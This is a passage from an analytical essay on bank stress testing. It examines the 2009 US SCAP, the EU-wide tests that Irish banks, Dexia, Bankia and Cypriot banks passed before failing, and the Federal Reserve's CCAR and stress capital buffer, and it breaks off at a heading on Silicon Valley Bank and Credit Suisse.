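A backstop doesn't guarantee an honest test, because officials have a motive to find a small shortfall when taxpayers may have to cover it. In early 2009 some analysts expected a whitewash. The total shortfall was below the consensus forecast, but the Federal Reserve judged its loss estimates to be about in the middle of outside analysts' estimates, as far as the two could be compared.

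Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, agrees that the backstop "played a big role" in SCAP's success. Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury in 2009. He also lists other support banks had at the time, including government guarantees on their borrowing and emergency measures by the Federal Reserve. He says that after the results, bank shares recovered and the price of insuring large banks' debt returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. With so much public support, these improvements can't all be credited to the test.

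Public money alone had not been enough. The Treasury began buying stakes in banks before SCAP, without examining the banks as closely, and the shares of the weaker ones still fell sharply in January 2009. SCAP added a figure for each bank, a requirement to hold the right kind of capital, and a deadline. It probably helped most by making the government's promise specific, and that promise made it safe to publish the figures.

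The next 50 banks are the nearest thing to a comparison group. Their shares drifted down from early March while those of the tested banks held steady. They could apply for the same Treasury capital after a review, but they had no test results and no comparable assurance that the government would support them. Their commercial property loans were also getting worse. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the test from that of the assurance.

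SCAP is good evidence that a crude test can lead banks to strengthen themselves when investors believe it and the authorities act on it. The $77 billion of extra common equity would have absorbed losses whether or not the supervisors' estimates were right. SCAP is much weaker evidence that those estimates were accurate. In February a senator asked Bernanke whether some banks were too big to fail, and he answered "Absolutely". The government would probably have rescued any of the nine passing banks that turned out to be short of capital, so the lack of failures among them is weak evidence that the passes were correct.

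SCAP also happened only once, in 2009, and the economy began to recover that July. The banks had little time to learn how to improve their results without reducing their risks, and the supervisors had no earlier scenario to repeat out of habit. The Federal Reserve said that the extra capital was not a new standard and that it did not expect banks to maintain it. SCAP could not show whether a test would keep improving banks' conduct once it became an annual routine.

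## The EU-wide tests: banks that passed and soon failed

In July 2010 European supervisors adopted the American practice of publishing stress test results bank by bank. They had no shared financial backstop, so each government had to fund any support for its own banks. Over the next seven years, at least seven banks that had passed an EU-wide test collapsed or needed a rescue.

### The 2010 test and the Irish banks

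The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national authorities, coordinated the 2010 test. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), it covered 91 banks that held 65% of the EU banking system's assets. Seven failed, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. A year earlier, the US test had found a shortfall of $74.6 billion.

The scenario was fairly mild. In it, the EU economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, compared with an actual fall of 4.2% in 2009. CEBS considered this severe because it came on top of that recession. Projected losses were large, at €566 billion over two years, but according to BIS's *EU bank stress tests*, the banks' expected operating income almost exactly offset them.

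The pass mark was also easier than the American one. A bank needed Tier 1 capital of 6% of its risk-weighted assets, with no separate minimum for common equity. Citigroup had shown in 2009 that a bank could meet such a requirement with very little common equity. The European figures included about €170 billion of government support. Even so, another 20 banks ended the scenario with Tier 1 ratios between 6% and 7%.

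Investors were most worried about government debt. A bank's trading book holds the bonds it intends to trade, valued at market prices, and its banking book holds most of its other bonds and loans. The test cut the value of Greek government bonds by 23.1% and Irish ones by 12.8%, but only in the trading book. CEBS derived these cuts from market yields and acknowledged that its method excluded a government default.

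Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, called the exercise "comprehensive and rigorous" and said it confirmed the resilience of the banking system, but CEBS warned against complacency. In late November Ireland agreed a rescue package of €85 billion with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including up to €35 billion for its banks. The most costly Irish failure, Anglo Irish Bank, had not been in the sample.

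In March 2011 the Irish central bank published the results of its own test, which used outside specialists to estimate loan losses. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Irish lenders needed another €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall CEBS had found in the whole EU. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Irish test covered more Irish lenders, required higher capital ratios and added a cushion.

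The next EU-wide test, in July 2011, offers a better comparison. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that, without the capital promised that spring, the test's downturn would have cut the average capital ratio of the three Irish banks in its sample from 6.2% to −0.1%, using up all their equity. The capital measure was stricter than in 2010 and the Irish economy had deteriorated, but the gap between the two results is probably too large for those changes to explain. The 2010 test had probably underestimated the losses on Irish loans.

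### Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, made the test stricter. It measured core Tier 1 capital, which is nearly all common equity, and set the pass mark at 5%. It reported on 15 July that eight of 90 banks had failed the test, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion.

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments and had 5.5 million private customers, passed the 2011 test easily. Its *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011) reports a capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2010 and 10.4% at the end of the adverse scenario. Three months after the test, the group was being broken up. On 20 October the Belgian state bought its Belgian bank for €4 billion, and in December the European Commission (2011) approved a temporary guarantee by Belgium, France and Luxembourg of up to €45 billion for borrowing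 by the rest of the group.

Critics blamed the test's treatment of government debt. Dexia had lent €57.5 billion to central and local governments, but held only about €0.5 billion of that in its trading book. The test cut bond prices only in the trading book, so the cuts cost Dexia €4 million. For the banking book, the EBA told banks to set money aside according to each government's credit rating. It assumed that governments with the lowest rating had a 36.15% chance of default and that a default would bring a 40% loss, so the expected loss on their debt was about 15%. Dexia's provisions for government debt reached €765 million in the scenario, or 1.3% of its lending to governments.

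These losses look too small, but a Greek default alone would not have changed the result. Dexia had €3.5 billion of Greek government debt, and writing off all of it would have left the bank with a ratio of about 8%. Falling below 5% would have taken another €4.4 billion of losses, equal to more than a quarter of its Italian government debt.

The choice of capital ratio mattered more. Supervisors assumed that loans to governments were very safe, so Dexia's €548 billion of assets counted as €141 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its core capital of €17 billion was 12.1% of its risk-weighted assets but 3.1% of its total assets.

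The measure of capital was generous as well. Dexia owned bonds that it did not plan to trade but might sell, which accountants call "available for sale". Their market value had fallen, and accounting rules deducted the loss from equity. Supervisors added €9.4 billion back when they calculated regulatory capital. Without that adjustment, the stressed ratio would have been roughly

$$\frac{15.2 - 9.4}{146.4} = 4.0\%$$

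with amounts in billions of euros. On this measure, Dexia would have failed. The calculation is crude, because it ignores tax and probably counts some losses twice. There was also a reason for the adjustment, since a bank that holds a bond until it matures gets its money back unless the borrower defaults. But the bank must be able to finance the bond until then, and Dexia couldn't.

Dexia made long-term loans and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. Governments rescued it in 2008, and the EU's conditions required it to cut short-term funding from 30% of its balance sheet at the end of 2009 to 11% by the end of 2014. On 29 April 2011, eleven weeks before Dexia passed the stress test, the independent trustee monitoring its progress reported that it had missed its target for stable funding, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760*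 (2014).

In the test, Dexia's cost of funding rose from 2.07% to 4.72%, but the bank could still borrow as much as it needed.

According to the Commission's decision, interest rates fell sharply in the summer of 2011, and the derivatives Dexia had used to protect itself against rising rates lost value. Gains on its fixed-rate loans should have matched this loss, but they brought in no cash, while the other parties to the derivatives demanded more collateral. The Commission gives the extra amount only as a range, from €5 billion to €20 billion. Meanwhile, some of the bonds Dexia had issued were maturing, and the assets it pledged to borrow money were losing value.

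Dexia announced a loss of almost €4 billion for the second quarter, compared with a projected net loss of about €1.6 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. The actual loss came largely from a decision in May to sell assets faster. Dexia had disclosed those sales in its test results, but there they lowered the capital ratio by only 0.3 percentage points because they also reduced risk-weighted assets. On 3 October the rating agency Moody's downgraded the Belgian bank, and its customers withdrew several hundred million euros within a week.

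The EBA had partly anticipated this. In its July report, it warned that a worsening government debt crisis could make funding more expensive or unavailable, and that passing the 5% mark was "necessary but not sufficient". When Dexia ran into trouble, the Commission said that the bank's pass did not reflect badly on the tests (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded more, telling the European Parliament that "we did not manage to reassure markets" (City AM, *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

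### Bankia and the Cypriot banks

Funding problems don't explain every later failure among the banks that passed in July 2011. Bankia was formed from a merger of seven Spanish savings banks, and its parent company passed with a capital ratio of 5.4%. Five days later Bankia sold about €3.1 billion of new shares, many of them to small savers. In May 2012 it restated its 2011 result from a profit of about €300 million to a loss of about €3 billion, and asked for €19 billion of public money. That September, outside consultants hired by the Spanish authorities ran a stress test and estimated that the group would be €24.7 billion short of capital in a severe downturn.

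Bankia's main problem was bad property loans, which the 2011 test was meant to cover. But a stress test starts from a bank's accounts, and Bankia's accounts understated the losses it had already suffered. Bankia was so close to the pass mark that it might have failed under a harsher scenario, but that would not have revealed how bad its loans were. The new shareholders lost nearly everything, though nobody can say how many had relied on the test result.

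Cyprus had two banks in the test, Bank of Cyprus and Marfin Popular, later called Laiki. The EBA's figures show that one finished with a ratio between 5% and 6% and the other between 6% and 7%. Without the capital raised earlier that year, one of them would have failed.

Cypriot banks held about 6% of the €98.2 billion of Greek government debt in the sample, or roughly €6 billion. In March 2012, within the two years that the test covered, Greece's private lenders had to accept a 53.5% cut in the face value of their bonds, well above the test's expected loss of about 15% for the worst-rated debt. Laiki and Bank of Cyprus also had bad loans in Greece and at home. The Cypriot state put €1.8 billion into Laiki in 2012 but could not afford to do more. In March 2013 the authorities closed Laiki and turned part of the large deposits at Bank of Cyprus into shares.

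The EBA had published banks' holdings of government debt so that investors could estimate such losses. It expected the direct losses from a deeper Greek crisis to fall mainly on banks in the troubled countries, where support packages would cover them, and it named the packages for Ireland, Portugal and Greece. Cypriot banks had large losses from Greece, but Cyprus had no such package.

### National supervisors and national money

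The EBA used figures that each bank sent through its national supervisor, and the EBA's report disclaims responsibility for errors in them. EBA staff and experts from other authorities challenged the results, and over three rounds some banks' figures changed materially. But the EBA relied on each bank and its national supervisor to assess the quality of the bank's assets, so it had little chance of catching Bankia's problem.

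National supervisors had reasons to hope for a good result, because a failure would reflect badly on their own work and might leave their government with a bill. Dexia's capital already included €3.5 billion of shares that governments had bought. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* fully endorsed the July result and said the test's assumptions were intended to restore confidence. This doesn't show that any supervisor altered a figure.

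Politics also limited the scenario. The EBA explained that leaving out a default was consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent one. Publishing a default scenario could have suggested to investors that the EU doubted its own promise. The Cypriot banks passed partly because the test left out a default, the event that investors feared most.

The lack of a common backstop made all of this worse. The BIS noted that in 2010 some governments had backstops in place before the results came out, while others announced that money was available if needed. The US Treasury could promise to fill any gap because investors did not doubt its ability to pay. In Ireland, and later in Cyprus, the banks' losses also weakened the government that was supposed to save them, and Ireland's losses were so large that its government needed a rescue too.

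The EBA also could not make every bank publish its results. It tested 91 banks in 2011 and released results for 90. According to *2011 EU wide stress test results*, on the blog Credit Writedowns, the missing bank was Germany's Helaba, which had pulled out at the last moment after failing. The EBA's report confirms the numbers but does not name the bank.

Even so, the 2011 test prompted banks to raise capital. The European Banking Authority (EBA) counted new capital only if a bank had raised or fully committed to it by 30 April. In a statement on the results, the EBA described a cluster of board meetings in the days before the deadline, at which banks decided to raise capital. The tested banks added about €50 billion in four months. Without that capital, 20 banks would have failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion.

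The test did not cause all of that. Part of it came from governments, including the Irish one, and banks also knew that stricter capital rules were coming. But the timing of the board meetings is good evidence that the deadline mattered, and the argument from precedent depends on evidence of this kind. A bank near 5% had a strong reason to raise capital before the deadline, whether or not the supervisors' model was accurate.

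Dexia shows the limit of that argument. Its stressed ratio was more than twice the pass mark, so the test gave it no reason to change anything. The pressure fell on banks that looked weak, so an inaccurate test put pressure on the wrong banks. A test can improve conduct without being precise, but it has to identify roughly which firms need to improve.

### Repairs, 2011 to 2016

European leaders responded to the autumn crisis with a simpler instrument, a capital requirement that involved no hypothetical recession. The EBA told 71 banks to hold core capital of 9% of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012, plus a temporary reserve based on the market value of the government debt they held. Dexia Bank Belgium (2011), which the Belgian state had just bought, described these terms in a statement. In December 2011 the EBA put the total shortfall at €114.7 billion, about 46 times the July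 figure.

Most of that difference comes from demanding 9% instead of 5%, so it doesn't show that a fixed rule measures risk better. A bank could also meet the target by cutting its lending instead of raising equity, which does harm in a recession. Still, the exercise weakens the premise that no better instrument was available. Within five months of the test, the same authority was using a fixed ratio to demand far more capital, and it was counting the fall in government bond prices that the test had mostly left out.

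The ECB dealt with the data problem in 2014, just before it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. It first sent inspectors through the loan files of 130 banks, in what it called an asset quality review. They cut the reported value of the banks' assets by €48 billion. The ECB then ran a stress test starting from the corrected figures. Twenty-five banks fell short by a total of about €25 billion, though 12 of them had already raised enough to cover their shortfalls.

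This was the right remedy for a case like Bankia's, since a model can't correct for bad loans that the bank records as good ones. It also put a European authority in charge of work that national supervisors had done before. But a review on this scale takes many months, so it can't accompany every test.

In 2016 the EBA dropped the pass mark. Supervisors now use the results, together with their own judgement, to set each bank's capital level. The change removed both the incentive to finish just above an arbitrary line and the clear public consequence that had led banks to raise capital quickly in April 2011. A very bad result still stood out. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi ended the 2016 scenario with a ratio of −2.4%, and the Italian government had to recapitalise it the next year.

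### Banco Popular and the present test

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with many bad property loans, had a capital ratio of about 6.6% at the end of the 2016 stress scenario. This was among the weaker results, but it would have met the 5.5% pass mark used in 2014. The figure also excluded €2.5 billion of new shares that Popular sold in June 2016.

In 2017 the bank revealed further problems in its accounts, and depositors began to leave. On 6 June the ECB declared it failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash. Overnight, the EU's resolution authority wiped out the shareholders and some of the bondholders. It sold the bank to Santander for one euro, without using taxpayers' money.

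Popular's failure was probably more than a run, although it looks like a pure case of one. A valuation prepared for the resolution authority put the bank's worth between −€8.2 billion and €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of −€2 billion. The valuers had little time, which partly explains the wide range. Depositors may have been leaving because they suspected that the bank's loans were worth less than it claimed, a problem that a capital test is supposed to help detect.

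The EU-wide test of 2025 was broader and harsher than the one the Irish banks had passed. It covered 64 banks with about three quarters of the EU's banking assets. In its adverse scenario, the EU economy shrank by 6.3% over three years and the banks lost €547 billion, which cut their combined capital ratio by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. Banks still made most of the projections themselves under the EBA's rules, but the EBA now projected their interest income. The test still measured capital and did not simulate a run.

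For 2026 the ECB planned a reverse stress test of geopolitical risk. Each bank has to work out which plausible events would lower its capital ratio by three percentage points, instead of applying a given scenario. This might help with the problem of 2011, because a bank can consider an event that no European authority wants to put in an official scenario. But the bank can also choose events that make it look good, and the results will be harder to compare.

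### Can a capital test be blamed for missing a run?

Defenders of the tests argue that a capital test shouldn't be blamed for missing a run, because it estimates whether losses would use up a bank's equity, not whether lenders will lose confidence. CEBS stated in 2010 that it had not directly tested liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it. The table shows how far this defence applies to each failure.

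| Bank | Test | Result | Failure or rescue | Main cause | Did the test cover the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland | July 2010 | Above the 6% pass mark | November 2010 | Property loan losses, then loss of funding | Loan losses, but too mildly; not funding |
| Dexia | July 2011 | 10.4%, pass mark 5% | October 2011 | Loss of funding and demands for collateral | Only a higher cost of funding |
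| Bankia | July 2011 | 5.4%, pass mark 5% | May 2012 | Property losses missing from its accounts | Property losses, but not errors in the accounts |
| Laiki and Bank of Cyprus | July 2011 | One at 5–6%, the other at 6–7%, pass mark 5% | Laiki 2012, both March 2013 | Losses on Greek debt and on loans | Loan losses; not a Greek default |
| Banco Popular | July 2016 | About 6.6%, no pass mark | June 2017 | Deposit run after doubts about property loans | Property losses; not a run |

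The defence is strongest for Dexia, which ran out of funding while its regulatory capital was still well above the minimum, although a measure that counted the fall in bond prices would have shown a much weaker bank. It holds in part for Popular, which suffered a real run but also faced real doubts about its loans. It is weak for Ireland and fails for Bankia and the Cypriot banks, where the main problem was losses that a capital test is meant to estimate.

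It is reasonable to say that a capital test doesn't predict whether lenders will leave, but this defence also fits badly with the tests' stated purpose. The Belgian central bank and Dexia both described the 2011 test as meant to restore confidence, and the confidence that mattered most was that of lenders deciding whether to keep funding the banks. A supervisor that uses this defence can't reasonably offer a pass as a reason to keep lending unless it has separately checked that the bank could cope if lenders left.

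## The Federal Reserve's annual test and what it made banks do

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress made stress testing of large US banks permanent, requiring an annual test and a published summary of the results. As Tarullo notes, the law left the Federal Reserve to decide what should happen to a bank that did badly. The Federal Reserve tied the results to banks' payouts to shareholders through the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), which it first ran in 2011. CCAR is a better case than the 2009 test for judging whether testing disciplines banks, because it ran every year, outside a crisis, with a penalty for poor results.

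### How an objection worked

Each year the banks in CCAR, roughly 20 at first, submitted capital plans that included the dividends and share buybacks they wanted to make. The Federal Reserve projected each bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters, mostly with its own models. It then subtracted the planned payouts, assuming the bank would keep making them all through the hypothetical recession. If any capital ratio fell below its minimum in any quarter, the Federal Reserve would normally object and the bank had to submit a plan with smaller payouts, so banks in effect had to fund two years of payouts in advance.

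Take again the example bank from the first section, with equity of 120, risk-weighted assets of 1,000, losses of 60 and revenue of 25. Suppose it plans to pay dividends of 5 a year for two years and to buy back 35 of its shares, which makes 45 in total. If all the payouts come before the low point, its capital ratio falls to

$$\frac{120 - 60 + 25 - 45}{1{,}000} = 4.0\%$$

The minimum is 4.5%, so the Federal Reserve objects. The bank cuts its buybacks from 35 to 30 and now exactly meets the minimum. It has strengthened itself without new investors by keeping 5 that it would have given to its shareholders.

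From 2014 the Federal Reserve assumed that each bank's balance sheet would grow slightly during the recession, so banks could no longer meet the minimum by projecting that they would shrink. If the example bank's risk-weighted assets grew by 5%, even its revised plan would leave it at 4.3%, and it would have to cut its payouts again. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to have enough capital to keep lending in a recession, when the easiest way for a bank to protect its capital ratio is to turn borrowers away.

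The Federal Reserve could also object to a bank's planning, even if its numbers were fine. Tarullo traces this power to the discovery, during the 2009 test, that many of the largest banks needed days to add up how much they would lose if a single trading partner failed, because the information was spread across different parts of the company. Such a bank can't reliably estimate its losses in a downturn that the Federal Reserve has not thought of.

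Citigroup received an objection of this kind in March 2014. Its projected capital stayed above the minimums, but the Federal Reserve found weaknesses in how it projected losses and revenue in parts of its global business. Citigroup had to give up a planned dividend increase, and the Federal Reserve accepted its next plan a year later. CCAR therefore gave even banks well above the minimum a reason to improve, whereas Dexia had needed only a comfortable capital ratio to pass in 2011.

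Federal Reserve staff disagreed about whether to publish each bank's results. Opponents feared a slow run on any bank that fell short, because the crisis fund behind the 2009 test was gone. Supporters replied that such a bank could reduce its payouts, and that the hypothetical recession was unlikely. Tarullo, then the governor in charge of supervision, says the supporters proved right, although the shares of banks that failed the test sometimes dropped.

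A supervisor can publish bad results without a public backstop if the weak banks are profitable and have time to retain their profits. In a crisis, they may have neither profits nor time, so CCAR doesn't show that the backstop was unnecessary in 2009 or that the European tests didn't need one.

### The stress capital buffer

Banks complained that CCAR was unpredictable and that the Federal Reserve ran it separately from the ordinary capital rules. They also objected to the assumption that they would keep paying out money in a crisis, and Tarullo accepts that they had a point, because other rules would by then have forced them to cut back. In 2020, after a review that had begun five years earlier, the Federal Reserve replaced the annual approval of payouts with the stress capital buffer:

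$$\text{buffer} = \max\left(2.5\%,\ \ \text{projected fall in capital ratio} + \frac{\text{four quarters of dividends}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}\right)$$

The example bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in the scenario, from 12% to 8.5%. Adding 0.5 points for a year's dividends of 5 gives a buffer of 4%. The bank must hold this buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, so it needs a capital ratio of 8.5%. A bank that started at 8.5% could go through the projected recession, pay a year of dividends, and still meet the 4.5% minimum. The country's largest and most interconnected banks must also hold a surcharge.

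A bank whose capital drops below its requirement can stay open. But it faces limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, and the payout limits tighten as its capital falls further.

The example bank needed its full 12% under CCAR to win approval for payouts of 40 over two years, but under the new rule it needs only 8.5%. The new rule ignores buybacks and the second year of dividends, on the theory that the bank will stop paying them when trouble comes. It is less clear whether the rule is easier for the largest banks, because their surcharges had not previously counted in CCAR. But Tarullo says that regional banks, which have no surcharge, ended up with lower requirements. Lael Brainard, a governor who had supported the idea of the buffer early on, voted against the final version.

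The Federal Reserve also stopped objecting to the quality of banks' planning and moved that assessment into ordinary supervisory examinations. Barr thinks the new system may have made the exercise less valuable, because it left the Federal Reserve less room to consider what was unusual about an individual bank.

The 2.5% floor also weakens the link between the test and the requirement. In the results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June 2026, the projected fall was less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks. Dividends would push some of these banks above the floor, but any that stayed below it would have the same buffer as a bank that had never taken the test. Such a bank can't lower its buffer by becoming safer, and it can take on somewhat more of the tested risk before its buffer rises.

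The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, because in February the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this would leave the buffers at "outdated levels". The tested banks' loans had grown by around 10% during 2025, mainly in credit cards and lending to businesses, and the frozen buffers did not reflect that growth. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the governors voted 6 to 1 in September for changes that include averaging results over two years. Averaging makes requirements steadier, but when a bank's risks rise, its buffer reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

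### More capital, but from which rule?

Tarullo quotes a Federal Reserve estimate that common equity at the banks subject to CCAR rose from 4.9% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.3% in late 2018. For a bank the size of the example, equity would have risen from 49 to 123, enough to absorb two and a half times the losses it could before.

CCAR did not cause all of this increase. The increase is measured from the bottom of the crisis, two years before the first CCAR, so it includes the capital that banks raised after the 2009 test. The Federal Reserve also changed its definition of common equity capital during that period, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A comparison with smaller, untested banks would not fully isolate the test's effect either, because many of the Dodd-Frank Act's other rules also applied only to large banks.

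Barr says that the test "directly contributed" to the increase. This is hard to deny, since a bank that received an objection had to keep money it had planned to pay out, and other banks must have planned smaller payouts to avoid an objection. It is less clear how much the test contributed. Tarullo concedes that the Federal Reserve could have raised capital just as far by increasing its ordinary requirements. His concession is credible because he oversaw the tests for most of the period and had every reason to credit them with more.

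His argument for the test is that it is sensitive to risk. For example, two banks might each have risk-weighted assets of 1,000, but a severe recession would lower the first bank's capital ratio by 2.5 percentage points and the second's by 5. To keep both from falling below 4.5% with a single requirement, regulators would have to set it at 9.5%, so the banks would need 190 of equity in total. If a test identifies the difference, regulators can require 7% from the first bank and 9.5% from the second, for a total of 165. Neither bank would fall below 4.5% in the recession, and the first could lend more with the same equity.

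Now suppose the test mistakenly rates the riskier bank as the safer of the two. The uniform requirement would have protected that bank, but under the test it holds only 7%, and the recession reduces this to 2%, well below the minimum.

This is a problem for the argument from precedent. An inaccurate test can lead banks to hold more capital, but so can a simple requirement, which costs less to run. A test improves on that requirement only if it is accurate enough to put the extra capital in the right banks. Tarullo's defence is therefore better than the one about capital levels, but also easier to refute.

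### Better risk management

The evidence on risk management is less precise, but it fits the argument from discipline better. According to Tarullo, supervisors had long complained that certain banks were poor at modelling rare events that would hit them especially hard. Managers took the complaint seriously only once the Federal Reserve could block the banks' payouts over it. The test also required detailed data, so banks with poor information systems had to improve data collection across all their businesses.

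The banks acted after the penalty changed, while the supervisors and their complaint stayed the same. This is evidence that the penalty caused the banks to act, which the rising capital ratios don't provide. However, the account comes from a former regulator, who doesn't say how many banks improved or by how much. He also doubts that anyone can find out what executives learned from the test, because they would be unlikely to admit to investors that it had exposed poor risk management.

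These improvements did not depend on the accuracy of the Federal Reserve's loss estimates. A bank that can add up its exposures in an hour instead of several days is better prepared for any crisis, including one unlike the test scenario. But the improvements came mostly from the objections on quality, which the Federal Reserve has abandoned. Tarullo thinks supervisors could pursue the same aims through ordinary examinations, though probably with less force than when a bank's dividend was at stake.

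Attention to the test faded as well. In CCAR's early years, the television channel CNBC showed an on-screen countdown to the results. By 2014 the announcement drew less interest, although research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which Tarullo cites, found that market prices still reacted to the results in calm times. Feldberg told Congress that the tests remained very important for risk management but worried that they had become too routine. Barr went further in an October 2025 statement (Federal Reserve 2025). He expected banks to invest less in their own risk management, which the test had once improved, and to concentrate on managing their results in the official test.

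### Lending and risk-taking

A bank can raise its capital ratio in ways that are bad for borrowers. The example bank can go from 12% to 13% by adding 10 of equity, or by cutting its risk-weighted assets from 1,000 to about 923. The second option means fewer or safer loans. In 2014 the Federal Reserve banned banks from assuming that they would shrink during the hypothetical recession, but they could still make this cut beforehand.

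The test also makes some kinds of lending more attractive than others. In the 2026 scenario, banks lost 17.1% of their credit card loans and 1.5% of their ordinary mortgages. A bank above the 2.5% floor might therefore expect to lower its buffer by replacing card loans with mortgages.

But the test also counts revenue, which can offset even high loan losses. Synchrony, a credit card lender, had the highest projected loan loss rate of all 32 banks, at 20.7%, yet its capital ratio fell only from 12.6% to 12.5% because the model projected more than enough revenue from its remaining customers to cover the losses. First Citizens had a projected loss rate of 8.6%, but its ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points. The test therefore penalizes lending whose losses the model expects to exceed its revenue, rather than all risky lending.

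That is sensible if the revenue projections are right. If borrowers who keep paying also borrow less in a recession, or if competition drives down what the bank can charge, a high-risk lender could look much safer than it is. A bank that changed its lending to suit the test might then become riskier.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges a related effect in its models. When banks earn more interest, the models project that they will also earn more in the recession. Banks' rapid loan growth in 2025 raised both their projected losses and their projected interest income in the 2026 test. Together with other changes in the scenario and in the banks, this left the overall fall in capital at 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 in 2025, although ten more banks took part in 2026 and the two totals are not fully comparable.

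A fall in a number like this is poor evidence of discipline, because it could mean that banks had become safer, that the scenario was easier for them, or that a good year had made the models' projections more optimistic.

### One recession, two sets of losses

Banks had to publish their own projections for the Federal Reserve's scenario, so readers can see how much the results depend on who builds the model.

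In its 2014 stress test, the Federal Reserve projected that the 18 largest banks would have a combined net loss of $188 billion in a hypothetical recession. The banks' own projections for the same recession added up to a loss of about $130 billion (Hirtle, Kovner and McKay, *Becoming More Alike?*, 2014). A year later, the Federal Reserve projected a loss of about $200 billion and the banks projected about $160 billion (Liberty Street Economics, *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?*, 2015).

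These gaps are large enough to affect capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's model projects a net loss of 35 for the example bank. If the bank's own model projected a smaller loss for the same recession, in the same proportion as in 2015, that loss would be 28. Under the present formula, the bank would then need a capital ratio of 7.8% instead of 8.5%. With the 2014 proportion, it would need about 7.4%.

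Part of the difference comes from how strongly each model links losses to the economy. Liberty Street Economics gives the example of one model in which loan losses rise in step with unemployment and another in which they rise twice as fast. If unemployment rises by four percentage points, the two loss rates end up four points apart, and if it rises by six, six points apart. The gap between the projections can therefore widen or narrow when only the scenario has changed.

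The Federal Reserve and the banks also made different choices that had little to do with forecasting. The Federal Reserve mostly counted loan losses when it expected them, while some banks may have counted them later, when the losses would appear in their accounts. From 2014, the Federal Reserve used its own projections of each bank's loan growth instead of the bank's, and more projected loans usually mean more projected losses.

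Hirtle and colleagues found that the gap between the Federal Reserve's and the banks' projections of loan losses grew by $20 billion between 2013 and 2014. The gap in projected net income still shrank, because the Federal Reserve went from projecting less revenue than the banks did to projecting more. In 2015 the projections moved closer together for most kinds of consumer lending but further apart for business lending.

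These mixed results somewhat ease the worry that banks would simply copy the Federal Reserve's models. But three years of results for 18 banks are too few to settle the question, and it is hard to tell from combined totals whether any particular bank was copying.

The Federal Reserve projected higher losses than the banks did in all three years, as one would expect if banks tended to judge themselves too favorably. This does not prove that the Federal Reserve was right, because the hypothetical recession never happened and neither side could check its projections against actual losses.

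Possible errors in projected revenue add to the uncertainty. Over the nine quarters of the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected that the 32 banks would earn $719 billion before losses and would lose or set aside about $718 billion, leaving roughly $1 billion. If this revenue came in 10% below the projection, with everything else unchanged and ignoring tax, the banks' combined capital ratio at the end of the test would be almost 0.6 points lower. The banks would still be far above the minimum, so the general finding that they could survive would hold. But 0.6 points is more than a third of the projected fall in the ratio, and the buffer formula uses each bank's projected fall to set its capital requirement.

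Supervisors can reasonably use such a model to conclude that banks with 12% capital are much safer than banks with 5%, but they have less reason to trust it to distinguish a bank that needs 8% from one that needs 8.5%.

### The real recession of 2020

A severe recession arrived in March 2020, when governments shut down much of the economy because of COVID-19. That year's test was already under way, using a hypothetical scenario the Federal Reserve had announced only weeks before. The economy was now heading for a worse downturn than the one in the scenario.

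The Federal Reserve's rules allowed it to write a new scenario based on the crisis in progress, as supervisors had done in 2009, and to ask banks for new capital plans. Instead, it kept the February scenario and published the results in June, as planned.

The Federal Reserve added a less detailed analysis of three possible paths for the pandemic economy. In the two worse paths, several banks came close to their minimum capital. The Federal Reserve capped dividends and suspended buybacks for the third quarter, and told every large bank to submit a new capital plan. Later in the year it ran a full test with an updated scenario but did not use the results to set requirements.

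Randal Quarles, the governor then in charge of supervision, argued that there had not been time to start again and still meet the June deadline. Tarullo finds this unconvincing. He suspects that an organisation which runs the same process every year comes to value the process itself, though he admits that an outsider can't know how much this mattered. He also doesn't rule out the more cynical explanation that the Federal Reserve's leaders wanted banks to be able to keep paying dividends. Whichever explanation is right, the annual test failed to do in a crisis what the improvised test had done eleven years earlier.

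The large banks entered the pandemic with far more equity than they had in 2008, and they came through 2020. But the government also gave households and businesses enormous support, and the Federal Reserve took emergency measures of its own. This help had largely removed the fear of a banking crisis by the time of the December results, so the banks' survival does not prove that the extra capital worked.

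People who lose their jobs can keep paying their mortgages and credit cards if they receive public money, so the support prevented many of the loan losses that the extra capital was supposed to absorb. It also makes 2020 a poor check on the models. Someone could run them on the actual path of unemployment, as Frame and colleagues did with house prices for the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test, but the models would probably predict too many defaults, because their link between unemployment and default comes from recessions with much less public help. Such an error would be little evidence of how accurate they would be in a recession without that help.

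## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: failures the capital tests did not cover

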